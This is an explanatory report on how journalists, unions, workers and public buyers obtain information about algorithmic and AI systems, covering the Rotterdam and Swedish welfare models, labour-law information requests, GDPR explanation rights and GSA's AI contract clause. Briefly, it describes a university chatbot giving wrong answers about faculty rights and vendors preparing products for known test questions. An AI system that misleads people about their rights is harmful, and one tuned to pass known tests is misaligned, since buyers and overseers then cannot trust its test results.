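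Rotterdam released the code first, but the code did not show how the model scored people. In BOSCO, a programmer decides how to treat a large family and writes that rule into the code. Rotterdam's code instead contained instructions for finding patterns in the records of 12,707 past investigations. It listed 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions of the person. A reader could learn from this that the model used gender, but not whether being a woman raised or lowered a person's score. The computer had calculated that from the data and stored the result in a separate file, the trained model.

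Lighthouse pressed for that file and eventually got it. The city seems to have sent the reporters the training data, without names, by accident, embedded in the files of some charts.

The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree checks a few facts about a person, such as whether she is under a certain age and whether she has children, and produces a number. The model combines the 500 numbers into a score. Anyone can read a single tree, but the same variable may raise the score in one tree and lower it in another, depending on the other facts about the person, so the practical way to find out how the model scores someone is to run it.

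The reporters therefore ran the model on many profiles and changed one attribute at a time. Suppose the model scores a 35-year-old father with good Dutch. The tester changes "male" to "female", leaves the other 314 variables alone and runs the model again. Since this kind of model always gives the same score for the same input, any difference in score must come from that change. Repeating this with profiles based on real records shows whether the effect is general or limited to a few unusual people. Lighthouse found that being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise the score.

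This is strong evidence about the model that neither the code nor any description by the city could have provided. But the method can miss some kinds of bias. If a model ignores nationality but uses neighbourhood, and immigrants live mostly in certain neighbourhoods, changing only the nationality does not change the score, even though the model gives immigrants higher scores. Some changes also produce unrealistic profiles, such as a newcomer to the country with thirty years of local work history. And a higher score harms someone only if it puts them over the threshold for an investigation.

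The test also cannot show whether the model was right about the people it flagged. To check that, the reporters would need to know what investigators found when they looked into people with high and low scores. The reporters had that kind of information in Sweden, but they did not have the model used there.

### Evidence without the model in Sweden

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning to choose which benefit claims to investigate, including claims by parents who stay home with a sick child. When Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked how the system worked, the agency refused, saying the information could help people cheat. This objection is more serious than the Spanish ministry's warning about hackers, since a claimant who knew what raised her score could change what she reported. It is weaker for attributes that people can't easily change,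 such as their sex or country of birth, and it doesn't justify withholding how often the system is wrong.

The reporters turned to another public body, the inspectorate that supervises social insurance. It gave them data it had collected on 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 over the benefit for parents of sick children. The algorithm had selected most of these people, but the agency had chosen 1,047 at random.

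The random group made the analysis possible. If an agency investigates only the people its algorithm selects, nobody can tell how many errors it would have found among everyone else. A random sample gives an estimate of how often women and men, or people born in Sweden and abroad, make wrongful claims. The reporters could compare this with how often the algorithm selected each group and how many of the people selected had done nothing wrong. In their 2024 investigation, they found that the algorithm disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree, and was also more likely to select members of these groups wrongly.

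These results go further than Rotterdam's in one respect, because they concern decisions made about real claimants and show whether the suspicion was justified. But they can't show which variables caused the disparity, and they describe the system as it was in 2017, seven years before publication. The agency could reply that it had since changed the model, and the reporters could not check this without access to the model.

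The method works only if an agency sometimes investigates people at random and someone keeps the results. Requesters can ask for these results even where they have no hope of getting the algorithm, and an oversight body or auditor may hold the data. Court files are another source. Civio analysed 250 court decisions to study a risk table that Spanish prisons have used since 1993 in decisions on temporary leave, and built a simulator that lets readers try the table.

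### Which systems can be read, and which have to be run

Source code is most useful for programs like BOSCO, in which people wrote every rule. A reader can follow an application through the code and find the step at which it fails. In the widow's case, for example, the program might have checked her income and stopped before it reached the rule for pensioners. A tester without the code would have to think of trying a retired widow with a high income, but a careful reader of the code would find the mistake without thinking of that case first. But the code does not contain everything that affects the result. If the tax agency's database has the wrong income for an applicant, a program with no errors can still wrongly refuse her.

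For a learned model such as Rotterdam's, a requester needs the trained model file, the definitions of the variables and enough of the surrounding code to run it. Realistic test data is the next priority. All of this is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and an agency that built or commissioned its own model will often have it all. The request should name the trained model, because an agency can honestly answer a request for "the algorithm" or "the source code" without including it.

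Neither approach works for the housing office's chatbot. The office has neither code that determines the answers nor a trained model, so even a Spanish court that applied the BOSCO judgment in full could not order it to release them. The vendor has code that fetches leaflets and passes questions to the model, and an expert might find a fault there, such as a search that never returns the newest leaflet. But that code would not show what the model writes once it has the right leaflet. Even the developer cannot tell from the weights how the chatbot will answer a question about income limits.

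If the office runs an open model itself, a requester can download the weights and only needs to ask the office for the prompt, the leaflets and the settings. The requester still has to run the chatbot, or a faithful copy of it, to find out how it behaves. Testing the effect of a single attribute is also harder, because the answers vary from one run to the next. A tester who changes "Anna" to "Amina" in a message has to send both versions many times before attributing a difference to the name.

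Many public services combine these kinds of software. A chatbot may explain the rules while a program written line by line decides who gets the flat. If a Spanish housing office has such a program and owns its code, the BOSCO judgment is a good argument for requesting that code, even if the request about the chatbot fails.

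## Requests by unions and workers

A union that wants to know how a private hospital or call centre uses AI has to rely on labour law, because public-records law is of little use against a private employer. Workers in Europe can also use data-protection law. Labour law binds the employer, which usually deploys the system, but the vendor generally has no legal duty to the union. The union can therefore get only what the employer has or can obtain from the vendor.

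### The American duty to furnish information

US federal law requires private employers to bargain in good faith with a union that represents their staff. The statute does not mention information requests, but the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces it, has held since 1936 that the duty to bargain includes a duty to give the union relevant information. *CenturyTel of Montana, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, recounts the 1936 case. A button manufacturer said it could not afford to improve pay or hours, but gave no evidence and refused to produce its books or have them audited. The board faulted the company for refusing either to prove its claim or to allow independent verification.

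The Supreme Court took the same view in *NLRB v. Truitt Manufacturing Co.* (1956), so an employer that says in bargaining that it cannot afford a raise may have to prove it. The same principle could apply to claims about AI. If an employer says its new AI assistant makes calls a third shorter and that each worker should therefore take more of them, the union has a good argument for seeing the figures. But most of the precedents concern claims that a company cannot afford a raise, and an employer can avoid the duty by making a vaguer claim, so a union should try to get a specific claim on record before it asks for proof.

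A union can also request information when the employer has made no claim. In *NLRB v. Acme Industrial Co.* (1967), a union noticed machinery leaving a plant and asked where it was going, because the contract protected employees if the company moved equipment elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that the company had to answer because the information would probably be relevant and useful to the union, even though the union had not shown a breach of contract. Lawyers call this a "discovery-type" standard, after the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. It lets a union find out whether a complaint is worth pursuing.

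The board presumes that information about the pay and conditions of the employees a union represents is relevant. The union has to explain why it needs anything else. The presumption would probably cover an AI system's ratings of union members but not the employer's contract with the vendor.

A dispute at CenturyTel, a telephone company, concerned how much a union must explain when it requests information. In August 2021 a union in Montana asked the company eighteen questions, mainly about non-union technicians who might be doing union members' work. The company replied that they were not. The union's business manager answered that the union had a right to check this independently. The board and then the D.C. Circuit held that the company had to supply the information, but the court ruled only in January 2026, more than four years after the request. The board had relied partly on evidence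 that the union first produced at the hearing. One board member objected to this, and the court did not decide whether he was right because CenturyTel had not raised the point in time. It is therefore safer for a union to name the contract clause and the events that worry it in the request itself.

The federal statute does not cover state and city employees. The caseworkers at the city housing office would have to rely on state law, and many states have laws that impose a similar duty.

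### The aptitude test at Detroit Edison

The closest American precedent for a request about an AI scoring tool is a dispute over a paper aptitude test. In 1971 Detroit Edison, a Michigan electricity company, had six openings for technicians to maintain the instruments in a power plant. Ten employees from the plant applied, but all of them failed the company's test, and it hired people from outside their bargaining unit. Their union filed a grievance because the contract required the company to promote the most senior applicant unless another was significantly better qualified.

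To prepare for arbitration, the union asked for the test questions, the applicants' answer sheets and their scores by name. The company refused all three but handed over its validation studies, which compared employees' test scores with their supervisors' ratings of their work, and an outside consultant's report on its testing programme. During the arbitration it added details of the scoring method and the scores without names. The company's lawyer later told the Supreme Court that the union had also received about 146 sample questions, similar but not identical to the real ones, and the weight of each test in the total score.

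The company also offered to release the scores of any employee who signed a waiver, and to give the questions and answer sheets to an industrial psychologist chosen by the union and bound to keep them secret. The union rejected both offers, arguing that it should not have to hire an outsider for ordinary labour-management work.

The labour board ordered the company to give everything directly to the union, provided the union kept the test away from employees who might take it. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the Supreme Court set that order aside by five votes to four, ruling that the board's conditions did not protect the test well enough. The company had spent time and money validating the test, which would stop working if applicants saw the questions in advance. The union was not a party to the court case that enforced the order, so a court might have been unable to punish it for breaking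 the conditions.

The Court also ruled, by six votes to three, that the company could insist on consent before it released named scores. The company had promised applicants confidentiality, and there was evidence that colleagues had harassed some low scorers until they left. Asking ten members to sign a waiver would have been little burden for the union. When the case returned to the Sixth Circuit, that court refused, in *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company*, to enforce the parts of the board's order that required the company to deliver the tests directly and release the scores unconditionally.

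The Court decided only how the company had to disclose the test materials. It could not consider whether they were relevant to the union's work, because the company had not told the board that they were irrelevant. A general warning to applicants does not remove the need for their consent to disclosure. The First Circuit, another federal appeals court, later heard a dispute over the named aptitude scores of 22 postal workers. The law firm Hinshaw's *Employer Need Not Disclose Result of Psychological Aptitude Tests to Union* explains that the workers kept a legitimate expectation of privacy, even though a notice had told them that the postal service could disclose results in certain situations.

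### What the case implies for an AI scoring tool

Suppose a private company uses an AI tool to score employees who apply for promotion, and the union believes the tool has treated its members unfairly. The union could base its request on what the employer in *Detroit Edison* gave or offered, although no court seems to have applied that case to such a tool.

| What Detroit Edison gave or offered | Counterpart for an AI tool | What the union could check |
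|---|---|---|
| Validation studies | A study comparing the tool's scores with later performance in the job | Whether high scorers do the job better |
| Sample questions | Sample applications with the scores they received | Whether the scores look sensible to people who know the job |
| Weights of the tests | The factors and their weights or, for a language model, its scoring instructions | Whether the stated criteria fit the contract |
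| Scores without names | The same, with each applicant's sex and age group | Whether some groups score lower |
| Named scores, with consent | A member's score and the data behind it, with consent | Whether the data about that member was correct |
| Test and answer sheets, given to a psychologist | Access to the tool for an expert bound to secrecy | How the tool scores applications that the expert writes |

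The validation study is probably the best document to request first, because the employer cannot easily argue that releasing it would help applicants cheat. Detroit Edison's psychologists had validated the test for the job in question. A vendor may instead have validated its tool on other companies' employees or in other occupations, or may have measured only whether it agrees with human recruiters, who can be biased. An employer with no study has to say so, and the union could use that admission in arbitration.

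Weights are less informative for many AI tools than they were for aptitude tests in 1971, when anyone who knew how much each test counted could recalculate the total. If a language model reads applications, its instructions may tell it to value experience, but they do not determine how much a year of experience adds to a score. To find out, an expert would have to repeatedly run the version that scored the members, because its answers vary.

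Scores without names are easy to provide but may prove little when few people apply. If ten people apply and all fail, the union cannot tell from their scores whether the tool favours men. Removing names may also not hide people's identities in a small group. The union would do better to ask for the scores of everyone the employer has assessed with the tool, perhaps along with any bias audit.

The employer's case for secrecy depends on what the tool measures. If applicants could raise their scores by using certain words, publishing the instructions could spoil the tool, just as publishing the questions would have spoiled the test. That argument is weaker for facts that applicants cannot change, such as length of service. The vendor may also worry that a competitor will copy its product. Having an expert bound to secrecy review the tool would be a reasonable way to address both concerns. A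 contract signed by the expert, the union and the vendor could also solve the enforcement problem that troubled the Supreme Court, since the vendor could sue if anyone broke it. However, the union would have to pay for the expert, whose report may have to leave out details the union wants to use.

Detroit Edison kept its tests in its own psychologists' offices, but an employer that uses a vendor's tool over the internet may see only the scores. In some cases the board has required employers to make reasonable efforts to get information from a business partner, though an employer that asks and is refused may have done enough. An employer will find it harder to argue that it cannot get the information if its contract with the vendor includes a right to audit the tool, and a union can ask the employer to use that right.

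Two recent board rulings address employers' grounds for withholding information. Bloomberg Law's case note *Case* (2026) reports that a Florida gaming and entertainment company had to let a union view video of an incident for which it had disciplined two employees, because the company had raised confidentiality too late. An employer that ignores a request about an AI tool for months may likewise lose the chance to claim that the vendor's documents are confidential. Law360's *NLRB Privilege Ruling Could Shift Fights Over Info Requests* reports a ruling that helps employers, in which the board found that unions have no right to documents covered by attorney-client privilege. Employers may therefore have their lawyers commission bias audits and then withhold the reports. The scores used in the audit would not become privileged just because a lawyer had received them, so the union should request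 those too.

### Requests about AI in the United States

In Project Nightingale, the hospital chain Ascension put its patients' records on Google's cloud platform, where Google's AI analysed them and recommended changes in care for doctors to approve. According to Bouverat, a law student writing for the blog OnLabor, the Michigan Nurses Association asked an Ascension hospital for the names of nurses whose own health records had gone to Google, the consent forms they had been asked to sign, the names of nurses who might appear in patients' charts, and the contract between Ascension and Google. The hospital said that medical privacy law barred it from answering the first three requests and that all four were irrelevant to bargaining.

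The office of the labour board's General Counsel, which decides whether to prosecute a charge, accepted in an advice memorandum that the requests had nothing to do with employment. The memorandum is not a ruling by the board and does not bind it, so Bouverat goes too far in concluding that the board has determined that employers need not disclose how they decide to use new technology. NLRB's *Ascension Borgess Hospital* (2020), a docket that appears to belong to the same dispute, lists a charge filed in March 2020 and withdrawn in January 2021, with no decision by a judge.

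The hospital could also object easily because the four requests were mostly about whose data Google had received, and none was about how the AI's recommendations affected nurses' work. The union would have had a stronger claim to records showing whether the system changed staffing levels, assigned tasks or produced data that managers used in evaluations. This claim would not automatically have entitled the union to the Google contract, but it could have asked for the parts that governed those uses.

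A dispute at the New York Times has a clearer connection to working conditions. In May 2026 the union that represents the newspaper's technology staff accused management of breaching the staff's contract by using AI to monitor their performance. According to NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026), the union had asked in March, April and early May for information about the company's past, current, planned and contemplated uses of AI and their effects on employees. The union filed two grievances under the contract and a charge with the labour board. A Times spokesperson told Fox News that the company would respond in due course, as it had to more than eighty earlier requests.

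The part of the request about monitoring seems strong, since the union needs it to enforce a clause it says the company has broken. Information about "contemplated" uses is harder to obtain, because an employer can argue that unfinished plans are not yet relevant. A list of AI tools would not settle the union's main complaint, that AI gives a skewed picture of its members' work. To settle that, the union would need some of the AI's assessments and the work they assessed. NLRB's *The New York Times Company* (2026), the docket for a charge of refusing to furnish information, showed the case as open in June. The newspaper's editorial, advertising and support staff, who are in a separate bargaining unit, had filed their own charge over AI information. Katz (2026) reports in *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala* that they were still fighting for AI protections in September,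 when they planned to protest at the paper's anniversary gala.

A union at California State University learned about an AI system by testing it. The California Faculty Association's *Unfair Practice Charge* (2025) alleges that the Sacramento campus's chief AI officer built a chatbot to interpret the faculty's union contract and announced it by email without telling the union first. Union staff tested the chatbot and found it gave wrong information about members' rights. The charge says the university stopped using it after the union objected. The union could recognise wrong answers because it knew the contract, so it did not need to see the model or the prompt. But the charge does not list the questions or say how many answers were wrong.

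The charge covered two other systems. The union also accused the AI officer of creating a mental-health chatbot for students, but he told CalMatters that he had only recommended ChatGPT to students who could not find a counsellor (*Cal State Faculty Seek Protections as Campuses Test AI Tools*, HSJ Chronicle). The university denied wrongdoing. In a March 2026 settlement, the campus agreed to meet the union before introducing bots mainly intended to do union members' work or to evaluate faculty. This commitment may be more useful than a right to request documents, because the union can ask questions while the university can still change its plans. It would not cover a general-purpose assistant that staff happen to use for such work.

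The union has a separate case over the university's wider AI programme, which includes a contract with OpenAI for ChatGPT. A hearing before the state's labour board was under way in mid-2026. According to the California Faculty Association's *Unfair Practice Charge on A.I. Initiative Filed Against CSU Admin*, the university maintained that the programme did not affect faculty's terms of employment, an objection similar to the Michigan hospital's.

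The union had no claim against the AI company in any of these disputes. Google did not employ the nurses, and OpenAI does not employ California's professors. An AI company does have to bargain with people it employs, whether alone or jointly with a contractor. Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) reports that the labour board ordered Google to bargain with writers and analysts who work for it through Accenture. Google disputes that it employs them and can now argue this in court. Even if Google loses, only those workers' union would gain a right to information from it, and only on matters relevant to their jobs.

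### Spain's right to the rules of the algorithm

Article 64.4(d) of Spain's Workers' Statute entitles a works council, the elected body that represents a company's staff, to know the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms and AI systems that affect certain decisions. These are decisions that may influence working conditions or getting or keeping a job. Unions therefore don't have to argue that this information is relevant. Parliament added the provision in 2021 in a law about delivery riders, but it applies to employers in general.

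The case that has tested it most directly involved Foundever Spain, a call-centre company. The union federation CCOO complained that Foundever used an algorithm to plan shifts and breaks without telling staff how it worked or letting them evaluate it. The National Court (Audiencia Nacional) ruled for the union on 4 July 2025. Bonnet Parejo (2025), in *El principio de transparencia algorítmica en el Derecho público español*, reports that the court found a breach of the union's fundamental rights and ordered the company to provide sufficient information about the system's parameters. This information covered the system's purpose, the variables it used, its general logic and the measures taken to avoid discrimination. The company could not withhold it as a trade secret, because the union needed it to represent staff.

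According to Bonnet Parejo, the order did not include the source code, a trained model or a chance to test the program. She adds that companies may still protect trade secrets and personal data where they can justify it, and that the court suggested supervised access or experts appointed by the parties for such cases. She cites a journal article for that suggestion, so it is weaker evidence of what the court said than her account of the order. The Workers' Statute requires staff representatives to keep information confidential where the company has a legitimate reason to ask. In exceptional cases, it also lets a company withhold particular secrets if disclosing them would seriously harm the company.

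Like the functional analysis Civio obtained for BOSCO, a list of parameters describes how a system is supposed to work. But a call-centre union can check some of it, because its members receive the results. If Foundever stated that breaks depend only on the expected number of calls, the union could collect a few months of rosters and see whether part-timers regularly got worse breaks than full-timers on the same shift. A discrepancy would give the union a precise question to ask, but it would not prove the description false, because managers may have changed the rosters by hand.

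### The Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of their personal data and a right to an explanation of some decisions. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a decision about them by automated means alone and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Self-employed people, who have no works council, can use both rights.

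Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola sued for access to their personal data in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. Worker Info Exchange, a British nonprofit that helps workers obtain their data, and a British drivers' union supported them. A court in Amsterdam rejected many of their claims in 2021, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely ruled for the drivers.

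In one case, Uber had blocked drivers from its app because its software had flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic. It therefore treated the decisions as automated and ordered Uber to explain them. In the other cases, Uber had to explain how it used drivers' data to assign rides and set fares, and Ola had to explain its "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles. The companies also had to disclose internal profiles of the drivers. They did not have to hand over the algorithms, but they had to explain which factors counted and how. They could not refuse by claiming trade secrecy in general terms.

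In October 2023, half a year after two of the drivers had won on appeal, a court in Amsterdam found that Uber had still not properly explained the automated decisions about them and held it liable for penalties of 584,000 euros. The drivers could not yet check whether the accusation of fraud rested on correct data. In January 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority announced a fine of 10 million euros against Uber, partly because the form for requesting data was hard to find in the drivers' app.

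Plain copies of data can be more useful than explanations if enough people share them. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers who had obtained their records from Uber. They found that Uber's median share of the fare rose from about 25 to 29 percent after it introduced a new pricing system, and that drivers' pay became less predictable. The drivers volunteered, so they may not be typical, and the records cannot show why the system set a particular fare. But the records are evidence of how the deployed system behaved, and they do not depend on Uber's description of its algorithm. A union could organise a similar study for other workers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting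 their data. If the proposal is adopted, employers might invoke it against such a campaign.

### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set out what an explanation must contain in its 27 February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had made the assessment and would not explain it fully, citing trade secrecy.

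The court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. She had to be able to understand which of her data it had used and how. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every calculation would not be enough.

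An employer might tell a worker rejected by an automated hiring tool that two more years of experience would have changed the outcome. This is more useful than a list of fifty variables, and the worker can check whether the tool had the right number of years. She cannot check whether two more years would have been enough unless someone runs the tool again with that change. Rejected applicants could compare their explanations, and if one of them had the extra two years, the employer would need to explain why that applicant was also rejected.

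The court held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the individual may see. National law cannot exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret. As with the psychologist in *Detroit Edison*, someone other than the requester examines the secret, but here that person is an official whom the requester does not have to pay. The official may not have the technical skill to tell whether the company has shown everything relevant.

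In the Austrian case, the company that supplied the score had to explain it, even though a different company had refused the contract. This is an important exception to the rule that workers can only make demands of their employer. GDPR's access right applies to a "controller", an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A vendor that builds its own profiles of job applicants and sells scores to employers may therefore owe those applicants an explanation. If the vendor only processes an employer's data on the employer's instructions, it owes no explanation and applicants have to ask the employer.

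Many workplace systems fall outside the right to an explanation because a person makes the final decision. A manager who reads job applications and sometimes overrules the tool that scores them has probably made the decision herself, unlike the Uber staff in the Amsterdam case. Applicants can still ask for their personal data, which should include their scores.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses this gap for people who work through digital labour platforms such as Uber or the food-delivery company Glovo. It covers automated systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, and its rules on algorithms also protect self-employed people. A platform must tell workers what it monitors and which kinds of decision its systems make or support. It must also disclose the main parameters of those decisions, their relative importance,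 and how a worker's data or behaviour affects the result. The Spanish provision does not expressly require disclosure of relative importance, so a driver could learn that ratings and location both count but not which matters more.

Workers get a short version by their first working day and can request a full one. Their representatives get the full version on request, before the platform starts using a system, and before it makes changes that affect working conditions. They also receive the platform's data-protection impact assessment. At least every two years, the platform must work with the representatives to evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, and give them the results. Individuals can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and the platform must give written reasons if it suspends an account or refuses payment.

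Most of this is still the platform's own account of its system, but the directive makes it somewhat easier to check. Representatives of platform workers can call on an expert of their choice, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. This addresses the Detroit union's objection to paying an outsider, though the directive does not expressly give the expert a right to run the system. Courts must also be able to order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, with safeguards.

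Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn these rules into national law. If a country missed that deadline, under EU case law a driver there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the driver can still use the GDPR, which applies directly.

What unions and workers can obtain also depends on existing national law. Portugal gave works councils a right similar to Spain's in 2023. Italy has required employers since 2022 to tell workers and unions about automated decision-making and monitoring systems, but a 2023 amendment limited this to fully automated systems and exempted those protected by trade secrecy. An Italian employer whose managers approve the algorithm's shift plans could therefore say that this law does not require it to disclose anything about them. A platform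 could not say this under the directive. Since 2021, German law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, and the employer pays for the expert. This applies to every employer with a works council, so a German call centre's staff can get help that the directive guarantees only to platform workers.

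## Contract clauses for public buyers

Public buyers have the most leverage before they sign, but few procurement officers write their own terms. Most use standard clauses, so the drafters of those clauses largely decide what buyers can find out. For US federal agencies, the main drafters are the White House budget office, which issued a December 2025 memo on buying language models, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies order from. GSA's clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. It may also apply to some cities' purchases, since state and local governments can buy technology through GSA's contracts.

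### What the budget office tells agencies to request

The memo, known as M-26-04, implements a July 2025 executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and do not favour "ideological dogmas". It calls these requirements the Unbiased AI Principles. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

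- the acceptable-use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- the model, system or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles, for which an email inbox is enough

Most developers already publish nearly all of this, so an agency that requests only the minimum learns little that isn't public. Only the card is likely to contain test results, and they usually concern the developer's model, not the product the agency is buying.

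Agencies may ask for more if their planned use calls for it, and Vought suggests that it may for systems open to the public. The optional items include system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. Most usefully, an agency can ask a vendor that did not develop the model to disclose what it added, such as its own system prompt, filters or further training. For a chatbot like the housing office's, the answer would describe much of the difference between the deployed system and the developer's model.

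These extra requests should focus on actions "directly relevant" to the two principles. A housing agency could justify asking how often a chatbot misstates income limits, since that concerns truthfulness. It would need another basis to ask how long the vendor keeps applicants' conversations.

The memo also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, terms that force a vendor to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. Most buyers lose little by this, but it matters more to an agency that wants outside experts to study a model closely.

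Vought tells agencies to state in the contract that the relevant requirements are material to eligibility and payment. This supports ending the contract for default if the vendor breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem. The wording may also help under the False Claims Act, which can make a company pay three times the government's loss if it knowingly lies about something material in order to get paid. An employee who knows that a test report is false can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, which gives the buyer some protection against false answers it could not detect itself.

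This protection is limited. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that labelling a requirement as a condition of payment does not by itself make it material. A vendor that openly declines to supply a document has not lied about it, so the agency's remedy is to buy something else, which it may not want to do.

### Three versions of GSA's clause

GSA put the memo into contract language through clause 552.239-7001, releasing a first draft in March 2026, a heavily revised one in June, and the final text at the end of September. The March text is GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). For the June draft, the table below relies on a comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also draws on two trade associations' criticisms, which quote or describe the draft. These are the Coalition for Common Sense in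 Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) and BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026). For the final text, the table relies on Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The last column is not a full list of the final terms.

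| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on request | Existing documentation on decision logic, test methods, known biases and performance | Much the same list | Documentation and test methods still due on request |
| Trade secrets | No exception | Vendor may withhold source code, weights and trade secrets | Not among the changes Will lists |
| Record of intermediate steps | Summary of steps, choice of model and sources used, with links and excerpts | Summary of steps, choice of model and retrieval methods | Not among the changes Will lists |
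| Buyer's right to test | At any time, with the buyer's own questions, on the system as configured for government users | Similar, but the government must explain an adverse finding | Government may run automated assessments |
| Change notice | 30 days before planned changes of system or supplier; 7 days after identifying a harmful change | 30 days before planned material changes; 7 days after identifying a harmful one | 7 days, for material changes that do material harm |
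| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for the cost of removing the system | Reasonable costs, no cap | Only after written notice and a failure to fix; the contracting officer sets the cap | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

In both drafts, the duty to supply documents covered only "existing commercial documentation". If nobody has tested the chatbot in Spanish, the vendor doesn't have to run that test. A buyer that wants a particular test should order it as part of the purchase or run it itself.

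The trade-secret exception GSA added in June covers more than the memo's advice on weights. Weights and source code are easy to identify, but a vendor can describe almost anything it keeps private as a trade secret, including its system prompt and error rates. To reduce that risk, the buyer can list the documents it expects in the order itself, before the vendor has a reason to withhold them.

The record of intermediate steps would help a caseworker more than most model documentation. Under the March draft, a chatbot that stated the wrong income limit would have had to show which leaflet it used, with a link and the relevant excerpt, so the caseworker could see at once that the leaflet was last year's. BSA objected that such duties could expose proprietary reasoning and require logging that vendors do not sell. That is a fair objection to requiring a full account of how a model reached its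 answer, and a model's own summary of its reasoning can be wrong anyway. But the objection is weak when applied to naming the leaflet, because ordinary software fetched it.

The right to test is the strongest term for a buyer that doubts what it has been told. The March draft also required the vendor to supply tools for running the government's questions automatically on "the production AI system", so the vendor could not provide a special copy instead. According to BSA, the June draft defined the AI system to include the prompts, knowledge bases and filters around the model, but the sentence that Will quotes from the final text refers to assessments "of the LLM" (large language model). A buyer would be wise to reserve the right in its order to test the product exactly as its users receive it. Otherwise a vendor might offer access to the bare model, and the housing office could run its 200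 questions without testing the effect of the outdated leaflet.

The drafts' seven-day deadline for giving notice of a harmful change ran from the moment the vendor identified the change, and a vendor that doesn't test its product after an update may never identify one. Even Anthropic's tests at first missed the faults in Claude Code. The drafts' 30-day notice was more useful because it applied to planned changes whether or not the vendor expected harm. The March draft also asked vendors to make reasonable efforts to let agencies try a new major version for 30 days before the old one was withdrawn, which would give agencies time to put the same questions to both versions.

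An agency that relies on a chatbot may be reluctant to use its power to suspend the product at any time. The liability cap can also be very low. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies access to their chatbots for a dollar, and a 25 percent cap on an order at that price would be 25 cents.

### What companies fought and what GSA dropped

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir asked the agency to withdraw the rule, and other objectors included Microsoft and Nvidia, according to an August report, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

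Several of the terms GSA gave up had little bearing on what buyers can find out. The March draft included a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that GSA had removed both terms by June. GSA had also replaced a flat ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models. The final text also drops most of the language on ideology. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the model prioritises accuracy and indicates uncertainty.

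Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, points out that vendors must still supply, on request, documentation and test methods tied to the Unbiased AI Principles, although GSA cut the list of principles from the clause. Vendors can look up the principles in the executive order. The government also keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will could mean very different things to different people. Two agencies could therefore run the same test on the same answers and reach opposite conclusions about the vendor.

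The right to test remained despite strong objections from BSA, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. BSA wanted GSA to replace the government's own benchmarks with widely accepted public ones. It complained that the June draft set no limit on the scope, frequency or method of tests, and that vendors cannot build a product to a standard they have not seen. It also said that many software companies have no way to let customers run automated tests.

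Keeping test questions secret helps the buyer, since a vendor that knows the questions can prepare the product for them. The housing office also couldn't use public benchmarks to test answers about this year's income limits. But a vendor that loses a contract over a secret test needs some way to contest the result, because the buyer may have marked right answers as wrong. The June draft offered a reasonable solution. The government could generally keep its tests private but had to explain the basis of an adverse finding, under confidentiality. The government could do that by showing the vendor the failed questions and then replacing them.

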